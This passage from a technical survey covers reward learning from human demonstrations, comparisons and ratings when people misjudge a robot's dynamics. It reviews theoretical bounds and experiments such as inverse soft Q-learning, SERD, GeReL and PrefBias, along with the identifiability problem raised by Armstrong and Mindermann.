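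| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, telling the robot to go right earns one point on average under either reward. Telling it to go left loses one point, and telling it to go up or down earns nothing, so a person would steer the robot the same way under either reward. But on firm ground, reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left.

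These are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, even if the learner would do well with most others. Such a pair may also be unrealistic. Few people, for example, want a robot to go diagonally right but not straight right. Skalse and Abate suggest that engineers might avoid the problem by ruling out unrealistic rewards in advance, as long as they don't rule out the true one.

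Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and the action may not be enough. This rules out S′-redistribution by itself, but the 2023 paper points out that S′-redistribution can still combine with *potential shaping*, which adds reward when the robot enters a state and subtracts reward when it leaves. These adjustments cancel out when the learner has the right transition probabilities. With the wrong ones, they leave a remainder that grows with the size of the adjustments.

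The 2023 paper also finds that even if the learner models the person perfectly, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward will have the correct optimal policies when the robot moves somewhere with different dynamics. The unknown penalty for a fall on firm ground is a simple example.

### Bounds on the damage

Hong and colleagues prove two results, one even more alarming and the other much more hopeful. The first applies to continuous actions, such as the force on a lever. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

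This person's behaviour is contrived, because they overrate the exact actions that happen to be in the data and behave as the learner expects everywhere else. A belief that a floor is slippery would not have this effect, because it would change similar actions in similar ways. Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to come up in practice, and they are probably right.

The hopeful result is a bound on the average squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$:

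$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,D, \qquad D \;\leq\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate and $\theta^*$ the true value. $D$ measures how much the person's actions differ from the learner's model of them, averaged over the states the person visits. $\Delta_P$ is the largest difference between the person's dynamics and the true ones in any state. $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay.

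The number $c$ measures how quickly a reward's fit to the data worsens as its parameters move away from the best-fitting ones. If the person's behaviour is close to the model, the true reward fits almost as well as the best one. If every reward far from the best one fits badly, the true reward must be close to the best one. The bound therefore requires a single best-fitting reward and a $c$ above zero, a condition called *strong log-concavity*.

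The bound on the squared error is linear in $\Delta_P$, so the belief about physics has to become four times as accurate to halve the guaranteed error. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound also multiplies $\Delta_P$ by 100,000. A bound that large guarantees almost nothing, so the case for optimism has to come from their experiments.

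Those experiments are encouraging because small departures from the learner's model led to small errors in the reward. In the gridworlds, simulated people underestimated a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction, so they headed for a distant goal past lava instead of stopping at a safe waypoint. In one of the three worlds, the reward error rose unusually fast as the belief got worse, but so did $D$. How much a belief changes behaviour seems to predict the reward error better than how wrong the belief is.

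Hong and colleagues also trained a program to imitate ten people who steered a simulated lunar lander. These people misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the learned reward fell as the researchers made the learner's model more like the imitation program.

However, the learner had to infer only one number in each of these tests, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With one unknown, there are few ways for rewards to cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate also object that real data usually fit many rewards equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first point but treat it as a separate problem.

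Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, avoid the question of which reward is right and look at how well the robot performs. In their setting, an expert demonstrates a task under dynamics $T^E$, and a robot with dynamics $T^L$ tries to visit the same states equally often. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a different car. Compared with a robot whose expert had the same dynamics, it loses at most

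$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in any state and $d$ is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. A 5 per cent slip that only one side has makes $d$ equal to 0.1. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot could lose up to 9 points, when the best and worst possible totals are at most 20 points apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 990 points, although the totals can differ by only 200. A small mismatch matters more when the robot looks further ahead.

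Viano and colleagues' bound assumes an expert who actually acts under different dynamics from the robot's, so it does not quite fit a person with a false belief about physics, who acts under the same dynamics as the robot and sees what happens. The bound fits better when the person draws a plan, because the states they draw follow the dynamics they believe in.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

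These theorems all concern demonstrations, and whether they extend to preferences depends on what people compare. Skalse and Abate's argument requires feedback that depends on rewards only through averages over possible outcomes. This holds when people judge plans by expected return or clips by cumulative advantage, so both kinds of comparison have the same problem as demonstrations.

People would avoid this error if they judged complete clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip, because comparing a clip in which the robot slips with one in which it doesn't would directly show how bad a slip is. But Knox and colleagues found that people also seem to consider what happens after a clip, so real comparisons probably don't avoid the error entirely.

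Hong and colleagues' hopeful argument should also work for comparisons, with the probability of a choice in place of the probability of an action. The important condition is even easier to check. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of edge tiles, a comparison adds

$$\beta^2\,P(1-P)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

to the information about a feature's weight. $P$ is the probability of the answer, and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in that feature between the two options. With $\beta = 1$, two plans that differ by four edge tiles add 4 units if the person is torn between them, but only 0.16 if they are 99 per cent sure. Engineers also need plans whose features vary independently. If every long plan avoids edges, the answers can't separate a dislike of edges from a tolerance for long walks.

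Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a theorem that deals directly with comparisons, although the inaccurate physics in it belongs to the learner rather than the person. The learner can't see the true state and has to infer it with an imperfect model. The bound on the reward error has three parts, which come from having few comparisons, from the imperfect model, and from a mathematical adjustment for uninformative data. More comparisons shrink the first part but not the part that comes from the model.

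They also show when errors in the inferred state stop building up. The error after $t$ steps is, on average, at most the error added at each step multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is low if the past quickly stops mattering. For $\alpha = 0.5$ the multiplier never exceeds 2, and for $\alpha = 0.9$ it never exceeds 10. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. A robot that has fallen off an edge and can't get back is the sort of case that makes this condition hard to meet.

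### Worse than learning nothing

A mismatch can leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases and calculated how much probability a learner gave to the true reward after watching them. They scored the learner by $-\ln P(\theta^*)$, where lower is better. With 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that has seen no demonstrations scores 4.16, while one that becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9.

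When the learner assumed that a biased demonstrator was merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial probabilities, because the wrong model made it overconfident. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which allows large errors when the person's behavior is far from what the model predicts.

Two of the simulated biases were false beliefs about transitions. In the *illusion of control*, the demonstrator raises each outcome's probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $n = 2$, a 5 per cent chance of slipping shrinks to 0.3 per cent. With $n = 0.1$, it grows to 43 per cent, which is the opposite of an illusion of control. In the other bias, the demonstrator overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones if pessimistic.

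False beliefs about physics don't necessarily destroy information about a person's objective. In the same simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better in many cases than one using the noisy model. When the learner knew the bias exactly, it learned more from some biased demonstrators than from perfectly rational ones. For example, an optimist may risk a dangerous route only for a large reward, while a rational person avoids the danger whether the reward is large or small and so reveals less about what they want.

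### How much performance a wrong belief can cost

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound for comparisons. Suppose a person compares single actions and always prefers the one they believe has the higher value, $Q$. The robot then learns to take the preferred action in every state. If the person's value for one action in one state is wrong by $\delta$, the robot loses at most

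$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof has three steps. First, the mistake changes the robot's behaviour only if $\delta$ is larger than the gap between the best action and the overrated one. Second, if the behaviour changes, the overrated action is worse than the best one by at most $\delta$. Third, the total loss is the loss per visit multiplied by the share of time the robot spends in that state and by $1/(1-\gamma)$. That share is at most 1, which gives the bound.

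With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 2$, the bound is 20 points. If the robot spends only 5 per cent of its time in the state, a refined version in the paper's appendix lowers it to 1 point. A false belief about a state the robot rarely visits therefore does little harm, unless the robot is moved to an environment where such states are common.

Dandekar and colleagues wrote the theorem for beliefs about the robot's skill, but the proof doesn't depend on why $Q$ is wrong. In the edge example, the false belief changes the value of the short plan by 18.9 points. The robot chooses its plan only once per run, so the bound on the loss is also 18.9 points. The actual loss is 4 points when the person is too cautious and 14.9 when they are too bold.

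$\delta$ measures the distance from an ideal belief, which Dandekar and colleagues define as one that leads to the best possible robot after training. This ideal belief need not be the most accurate one, and in one case in their experiment it apparently isn't.

The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid. The robot earned 200 points for reaching the goal and lost 200 for stepping on either of two cliff tiles on the straight route there. With probability $\varepsilon$, it ignored its instructions and acted at random. A simulated person judged 100 random trajectories, believing this probability was $\varepsilon'$. The table gives the trained robot's average return.

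| Person's belief, $\varepsilon'$ | True $\varepsilon$ = 0 | True $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | True $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 | True $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gives the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception is the column for 0.1, where it gives 1.47 and the false belief that the robot never slips up gives 3.11. The 95 per cent intervals extend less than 0.2 either way, so the difference isn't due to chance. Perhaps judgements that assume perfect control are more consistent and so easier to learn from, but the experiment does not test this.

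A belief closer to the truth doesn't always give a higher return, either. When the true value is 0.5, a belief of 0.1 does worse than a belief of 0. When the true value is 0, a belief of 0.5 does better than a belief of 0.3. Dandekar and colleagues say the most accurate beliefs generally give the best returns, which is fair for the best belief in each column but not for the ones in between.

These results are relevant to physics as well as skill, because a robot that sometimes moves at random behaves just like one that always follows its commands on a floor that sometimes sends it the wrong way. The researchers mention unreliable motors as one thing the random moves represent.

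### When a small error stays small

The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what can be learned from the data, and the edge example could fit either assumption. Hong and colleagues assume that every wrong reward fits the data noticeably worse than the best one. Skalse and Abate look for wrong rewards that fit equally well, and find them whenever the set of possible rewards is large enough.

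If the ground is firm and the only unknown is the edge penalty, the robot learns a penalty roughly proportional to the slip chance the person believes in. A believed chance of 5 per cent produces a penalty of about 5 points, 1 per cent produces 1 point, and 0.1 per cent produces a tenth of a point. Each percentage point adds about one hundredth of the points lost in a fall. As long as the ground stays firm, the robot never loses more than the total penalty on the plan it gives up. On the original map, it gives up the short plan only if the person believes the slip chance is about 1 per cent or more.

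The robot can badly misjudge how bad a fall is even when the person's belief is almost correct. Suppose each edge tile has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall and the person ignores it. The short plan's expected return is only 0.4 points lower than they think. But however small the true chance is, the value that best fits their answers still makes a fall about as good as reaching the goal, which is wrong by about 100 points.

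In practice, a learner might need an enormous number of answers to get there, because noise in the answers can easily hide such a small effect. With fewer answers, its estimate would depend mostly on its initial assumptions. In Hong and colleagues' bound, $c$ is close to zero for the cost of a fall, so the bound allows almost any error.

At home this hardly matters, since the robot loses at most 0.4 points per run. On ground with a 30 per cent chance of slipping, a robot with the same reward would travel along the edge and lose more than 60 points. A small error about physics is therefore fairly safe if the comparisons determine every part of the reward that will matter where the robot works. It is least safe when it concerns rare accidents, which have little effect on people's choices until the robot goes somewhere they are common.

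Theory so far offers little help with using a learned reward in a different environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, as someone new to a robot would be. It bounds the error in the inferred reward when people's behaviour keeps revealing how they rank the worse actions as they learn. For other learners, it can identify only the preferred action in each state. The paper leaves to future work the problem of finding rewards that still produce the desired behaviour when the environment changes.

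## Estimating the person's physics together with the objective

The learner could estimate the person's internal dynamics model $T_H$ as well as their reward function. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the type of bias often helped a lot, which gives some reason to think this could work. But the learner would have to infer two unknowns from one set of answers. Someone who rejects a path beside a drop may think a fall is likely, or may just dislike edges.

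### Inferring beliefs from how people steer

Reddy and colleagues get round this problem by supplying the reward function themselves. People steer something towards a stated goal, and the method puts any odd steering down to what they expect their actions to do. The method, *inverse soft Q-learning*, assumes that people choose actions with these probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

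$Q(s,a)$, the value the person places on starting with action $a$, depends on the dynamics they believe in:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_H(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Programs normally learn dynamics from records of a state, an action and the next state. Such records don't reveal $T_H$, because the next state is what really happened and the person may have expected something else. Inverse soft Q-learning uses only the states and actions:

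1. People attempt several tasks with known rewards, and the program records what they did in each state.
2. The program guesses a separate $Q$ for each task and a single $T_H$ for all of them.
3. As in learning from comparisons, it adds up a penalty of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ for every recorded action.
4. It adds a second penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\delta^2$, for each state and action, where $\delta$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation for $Q$ and $\rho$ sets how much such gaps matter.
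5. It adjusts all the guesses to make the total smaller, and repeats.

Without the second penalty, $Q$ could fit the person's actions without corresponding to any beliefs about physics.

In principle the program could treat the rewards as unknown too, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right dynamics too difficult to learn. A player who brakes late may underestimate gravity or may not mind a hard landing. The program can rule out the second explanation only if it knows there is a penalty for crashing.

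Several beliefs can fit the same actions even when the rewards are known. If everybody steers towards one target, any action is consistent with the person believing that it leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues use two *regularisers*, or restrictions that rule out such explanations, one of which is to collect data on several tasks. If someone presses "left" on the way to two different targets, the belief that "left" jumps to the first target cannot explain both choices.

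Their other regulariser, the *action intent prior*, assumes that people may mix up what the actions do but do not imagine impossible effects:

$$T_H(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} T(s' \mid s,b)\, f(b \mid s,a)$$

Here $f(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that someone who takes action $a$ wants the effect that action $b$ really has. Under this restriction, a person can believe that the left button moves the robot down, but not that it moves the robot across the room in one step.

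In simulations on a 7-by-7 grid, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The action intent prior helped when the simulated person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up changed from cell to cell. In another simulation, a person steered an object as if it had no inertia, and the program recovered that belief from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, far more than a robot's owner would give.

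### Twelve players and a slow lunar lander

The human test used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the 12 players made five recorded attempts at each of nine landing sites. Reddy and colleagues could run the game's physics but could not write it as an equation, so they drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and estimated how much weight to give each setting.

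Game speed affected the fit far more than the other parameters, and the players' actions matched a slower game than the real one. Players steered as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often hit the ground.

The researchers then used the estimate to help people play. When a player pressed a button, the program inferred where the player expected the lander to go next and took the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

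The study leaves some doubt about whether the players believed the game was slow. A player who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly would also steer as if they had more time. The assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with simpler ones to save effort.

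The distinction matters a lot for a program that learns from people's judgments, though little for one that helps them steer. A player with slow reactions but accurate beliefs might still judge a video of a landing well. The study also covers control actions rather than preferences, since no player compared two landings and the program was given the players' goal in advance.

Reddy and colleagues did learn an unknown reward in a further simulation. They first estimated $T_H$ from tasks with known rewards, then ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm with $T_H$ in place of the true dynamics. This gave accurate rewards, whereas the same algorithm failed with the true dynamics.

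### Learning rewards and dynamics from the same demonstrations

Two years earlier, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had proposed estimating everything at once from demonstrations. Their problem has three unknowns: the demonstrator's reward function, the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, and the true dynamics. The method, known as SERD, looks for the values that make the demonstrations most likely. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that likelihood is

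$$\sum_t \left[\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, R, T_H) + \ln T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the estimates explain what the demonstrator did, and the second how well they explain what happened next.

In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so that $T_H = T$. A simulated traveller crossed a map made from satellite images. Moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time in open country but only 30 per cent in forest. If demonstrators go round the forest, the learner can infer that the forest is hard to cross, even from data with few attempts to cross it. With this extra information, SERD needed much less data than the methods it was compared with, and its results transferred better to a second map.

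If the person has false beliefs, the same inference would mislead the learner, which would conclude that an easy forest is difficult because the person goes round it. If the learner stops assuming that the person's beliefs are correct, the second term no longer contains information about $T_H$, and the learner has to infer both what the person wants and what they believe from their choices alone. Herman and colleagues leave the case where the demonstrator's dynamics differ from the true ones to future work.

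In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also estimate an expert's rewards and beliefs about dynamics together. They add a prior, which is the set of probabilities the learner starts with, for how accurate the expert's beliefs are. A prior that makes accurate beliefs almost certain comes close to the matched-dynamics assumption, while a looser one gives more probability to misconceptions.

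Reddy and colleagues tried joint estimation on a simulated person with mixed-up buttons. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first, on tasks with known rewards.

### Learning from ratings with GeReL

A robot's owner often watches the robot without steering it, and Gong and Zhang designed GeReL for this situation. It estimates both a person's objective and their beliefs about the robot from a set of random robot runs and the person's rating of each.

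GeReL represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \Phi(s)$, and starts with a normal distribution over the weights $w$. For each state and action, its prior over what the person thinks will happen next is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over sets of probabilities. With parameters 8, 1 and 1 for moving straight ahead, left and right, the initial estimate is that the person gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Parameters of 80, 10 and 10 give the same estimate, but changing it takes more evidence.

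Gong and Zhang assume that the person imagines how the robot ought to behave, given their objective and beliefs, and rates a run by how closely it matches. If $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the person imagines, the expected rating of a run with $n$ actions is

$$\tilde\gamma = \gamma_{\max} \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the top rating. If the imagined policy gives a run's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the run should get $5 \times \sqrt{0.36} = 3$ stars out of five. The formula is a little odd when several actions are equally good. With two equally good actions, each has a probability of at most one half, so a run made up entirely of such choices gets at most two and a half stars even if nothing went wrong.

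The exact probabilities of all the possible objectives and beliefs are too hard to calculate. GeReL uses *variational inference*, which replaces them with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to be as close as possible to the right answer:

1. Draw a sample of reward weights and beliefs from $q$.
2. Work out the policy that a person with each combination would imagine, and the ratings they would give.
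3. Compare these with the real ratings, and shift $q$ towards the combinations that predicted them well.
4. Repeat until $q$ settles.

These steps increase the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(\text{ratings} \mid w, T_H) + \ln \frac{p(w)\,p(T_H)}{q(w)\,q(T_H)}\right]$$

The first term is high when the estimates predict the ratings, and the second falls as they move away from the priors.

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated person believed the robot's up and down actions were reversed, and another had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance between each method's estimates and the truth, so lower is better.

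| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all four mixed up | Belief error, all four mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs held at the truth | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

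Estimating the person's beliefs about physics cut the reward error by about half, while the methods that assumed those beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of what the person wanted. The test favoured GeReL, though, because the simulated people planned and rated much as it assumes. Real raters may care about how a run ended, or forget its beginning.

### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang also tested GeReL on people. A robot had to bring coffee from a café to somebody's office. In the rain it could use an umbrella, but it might then spill the coffee. Some participants watched clips of a humanoid robot and others watched clips of a wheeled one. Gong and Zhang expected the two designs to create different beliefs about what the robot could do. In the simulation used to make the clips, the humanoid was less likely to spill.

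The researchers recruited 20 people online for each robot and kept 12 after removing those who answered too fast or failed a check. Before seeing any clips, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

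People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, contrary to the dynamics the researchers had set. They then rated seven runs, and from these ratings GeReL correctly inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs about the dynamics were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

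The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly weak. GeReL had to get only two comparisons right, which guessing would do a quarter of the time. The researchers ran it separately on each participant's seven ratings, which are too few to reveal much about a whole set of transition probabilities, so the priors must have had a large influence. Calling the participants wrong is also a little unfair, because there were no real robots and the researchers had decided which one would spill more.

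The study did not directly measure what people truly wanted. It relied on their answers to the question about getting wet, which may themselves depend on beliefs about physics. A person who thinks rain will ruin a humanoid's electronics will care about keeping it dry, and may stop caring on learning that it is waterproof. Gong's doctoral dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), gives almost the same example, in which people prefer a waterproof delivery robot to stay under cover in the rain because they think it might break. The robot then learns to take covered routes even in sunshine. If the participants thought this way, GeReL matched a stated preference based partly on a mistaken belief about physics.

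### Neural networks and pairwise comparisons

GeReL needs a separate set of probabilities for every state and action, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Gong's dissertation extends the approach to such robots and to comparisons between clips. Its method, PrefBias, uses one neural network for the reward and another for the person's beliefs. Both are *Bayesian* networks, which have a probability distribution for each internal weight instead of a single number.

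PrefBias uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it adds the person's beliefs to the score of a clip:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \left[ r(s_t, a_t) + \ln T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right]$$

A step the person thought 95 per cent likely takes only 0.05 points off the score, while one they thought 5 per cent likely takes off 3 points. So the formula describes people who mark a clip down because it looks implausible.

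That is a different mistake from fearing what might have happened. The person who fears a 5 per cent chance of a fall on each edge tile takes 18.9 points off a path with four such tiles. A clip of the robot crossing all four safely would look quite likely to this person, so PrefBias would predict a deduction of only 0.2 points. To explain the other 18.7 points by beliefs alone, it would have to infer that the person expected a 99 per cent chance of a fall on each tile. Otherwise it would have to learn an objective that penalises edges, which is the error it was meant to avoid.

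Gong tested PrefBias on simulated judges in five tasks. In one, a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor, which it could handle, or a sandy one, where it might get stuck. The judge believed the robot would move unpredictably on ice but cope well with sand. PEBBLE, a method that learns only a reward, sent the robot through the sand. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias sent it over the ice and did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. PrefBias also beat PEBBLE with simulated hopping and running robots, although its results with the hopping robot varied a lot. In a lunar lander task with a wind the judge didn't know about, neither method matched the robot trained on the true reward.

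The prior again made a large difference. Gong assumed that people's beliefs are distorted versions of the truth, and so centred the prior on the true dynamics, which the robot had learned from experience. In a navigation task, this gave better estimates of both belief and reward than a random starting point.

Gong also tried choosing the questions for which the true dynamics and the person's estimated beliefs predicted the most different answers. This helped only slightly. Gong suggests that such questions may reveal a lot about beliefs but less about the reward.

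More recently, Lang and Forré analysed how much ambiguity about a person's values remains once the learner has a model of the person's beliefs about an AI system's behaviour, and when that ambiguity disappears. An exact model of those beliefs is hard to get, so they define a weaker requirement and propose using foundation models (large general-purpose neural networks) to build models that meet it. If a foundation model has learned common misconceptions about motion from what people write, it might supply a better prior for a person's beliefs about physics than the true dynamics do, but this is speculative.

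### Two explanations for the same choices

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour from that reward function.

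Observing the person more does not help, since the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and always plans as badly as possible. To rule these out, the learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*.

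Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies only when it is unknown how people plan. GeReL assumes that people plan sensibly given what they want and believe, so the objective and the belief must together explain the ratings. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that more than one combination may still explain them.

A small example shows how well the reply works. A robot stands in the middle of a column of three cells and has two actions, Up and Down. The person gets one point if the robot reaches the cell they want, and each run lasts one step. Someone who expects Up to reach that cell imagines a policy that picks Up with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. Under GeReL's formula, they would give Up 3.7 stars out of five and Down 1.3.

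| The person wants the robot at | The person believes that Up moves it | Rating of Up | Rating of Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top | Up | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| The bottom | Down | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| The top | Down | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| The bottom | Up | 1.3 | 3.7 |

If the person prefers Up, the ratings rule out the last two rows, so a known planner does narrow the possibilities, as Gong and Zhang say. The first two rows still fit the ratings equally well, even though one describes a person who wants the robot at the top and the other a person who wants it at the bottom. More ratings of the same two actions would never distinguish them.

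Changing what is in the cells may not help either. Suppose one person likes red tiles and knows what the buttons do, while another dislikes red tiles just as much and has the buttons reversed. If $r$ is the first person's reward, the two people value Up over Down by

$$r(\text{top}) - r(\text{bottom}) \quad \text{and} \quad -r(\text{bottom}) - \left(-r(\text{top})\right)$$

which are equal wherever the tiles are. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite person is back, but this time plans perfectly. A third button that leaves the robot where it is could separate the two. With a red tile at the top and plain ones elsewhere, only the person who likes red would rather see the robot press Up than stay put.

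Assuming that the person plans well reveals almost nothing about their objective if the learner can attribute any beliefs to them. For any behaviour and any objective that doesn't value all states equally, the learner can suppose that the person believed each chosen action would lead straight to the best state and every other action to a worse one. Reddy and colleagues' regularisers were meant to rule out this explanation. The restrictions on what people might believe therefore matter at least as much as the assumption that they plan well.

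GeReL and PrefBias restrict beliefs through their priors. In the column, a prior centred on the true dynamics favours the explanation that the person wants the top and knows what Up does. This is a sensible guess about most people, but when the data are ambiguous, it leads the learner back to the matched-dynamics assumption.

Either method may fail to detect the ambiguity. Each treats the objective and the belief as independent in $q$, so $q$ cannot represent that the person either wants the top and understands the buttons or wants the bottom and has them reversed. Instead, $q$ will usually favor one combination and understate the uncertainty.

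GeReL did recover the reversed buttons in simulation, probably because a larger grid provides more clues, such as ratings that vary more sharply near the goal than far from it. These clues are reliable only if people's ratings follow the formula closely.

A robot that picks the wrong explanation can act wrongly even if that explanation predicts the person's choices equally well, because the robot acts on the objective it has learned. In the column, it would go to the wrong end. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that if two theories of gravity always give the same predictions, either will do for practical purposes.

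### Data that separates belief from objective

The most direct way to break the tie is to ask people to judge runs against a stated goal. If the researchers say that the robot should reach the top and a person still rates Down more highly, they probably have the buttons reversed. The learner can then keep this estimate of $T_H$ while inferring the person's own objective. This would adapt Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method to use judgments instead of steering. It works only if people adopt the stated goal and apply the same beliefs in both stages.

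Another way to estimate a person's beliefs about physics is to ask them what they think will happen. A single answer to "Where will the robot be after it presses Up?" distinguishes between the first two rows of the table. Gong and Zhang asked a similar question about spilled coffee, but used the answers only to check GeReL's estimates. They could also have given GeReL the answers as data.

People's answers about an event may be less reliable when they care how it turns out. Economists have a similar problem, because they can't infer beliefs from choices without assuming that a reward's value doesn't depend on the event. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking about a related event in which the person has no further stake. The person's beliefs about this proxy under each possible outcome are enough to work out their beliefs about the outcomes. For a robot on ice,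 the proxy might be whether a warning light comes on, if people have some idea of how often it does so when the wheels slip.

Researchers can also change the consequences of an event without changing the person's beliefs about its probability. In the earlier choice between the short path beside a drop and the detour, which scores −2, one person believes each edge tile carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall, and another dislikes edges themselves, by 4.7 points per tile. Both value the short path at about −17 points, so their answers look the same.

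Now suppose that the researchers put a foam mat below the drop, so that a fall ends the run with −10 points instead of −100. The first person values the short path at

$$0.815 \times 2 + 0.185 \times (-10) \approx -0.2$$

and, with $\beta = 1$, chooses it 85 per cent of the time. The person who dislikes edges still values it at about −17 and almost always takes the detour. A handful of such questions would tell the learner which of them it is dealing with, although it must still assume that a dislike of edges would survive the arrival of the mat.

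Observed outcomes can also help. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility (2018)*, an economic theory paper, shows that an analyst with rich enough data on people's choices and what happened afterwards can detect incorrect beliefs, provided people value the same consequence equally in every state. In the robot's case, people would have to consider a fall equally bad on grass and on ice. The analyst can then compare how often falls happen with how often people's choices imply they expect them.

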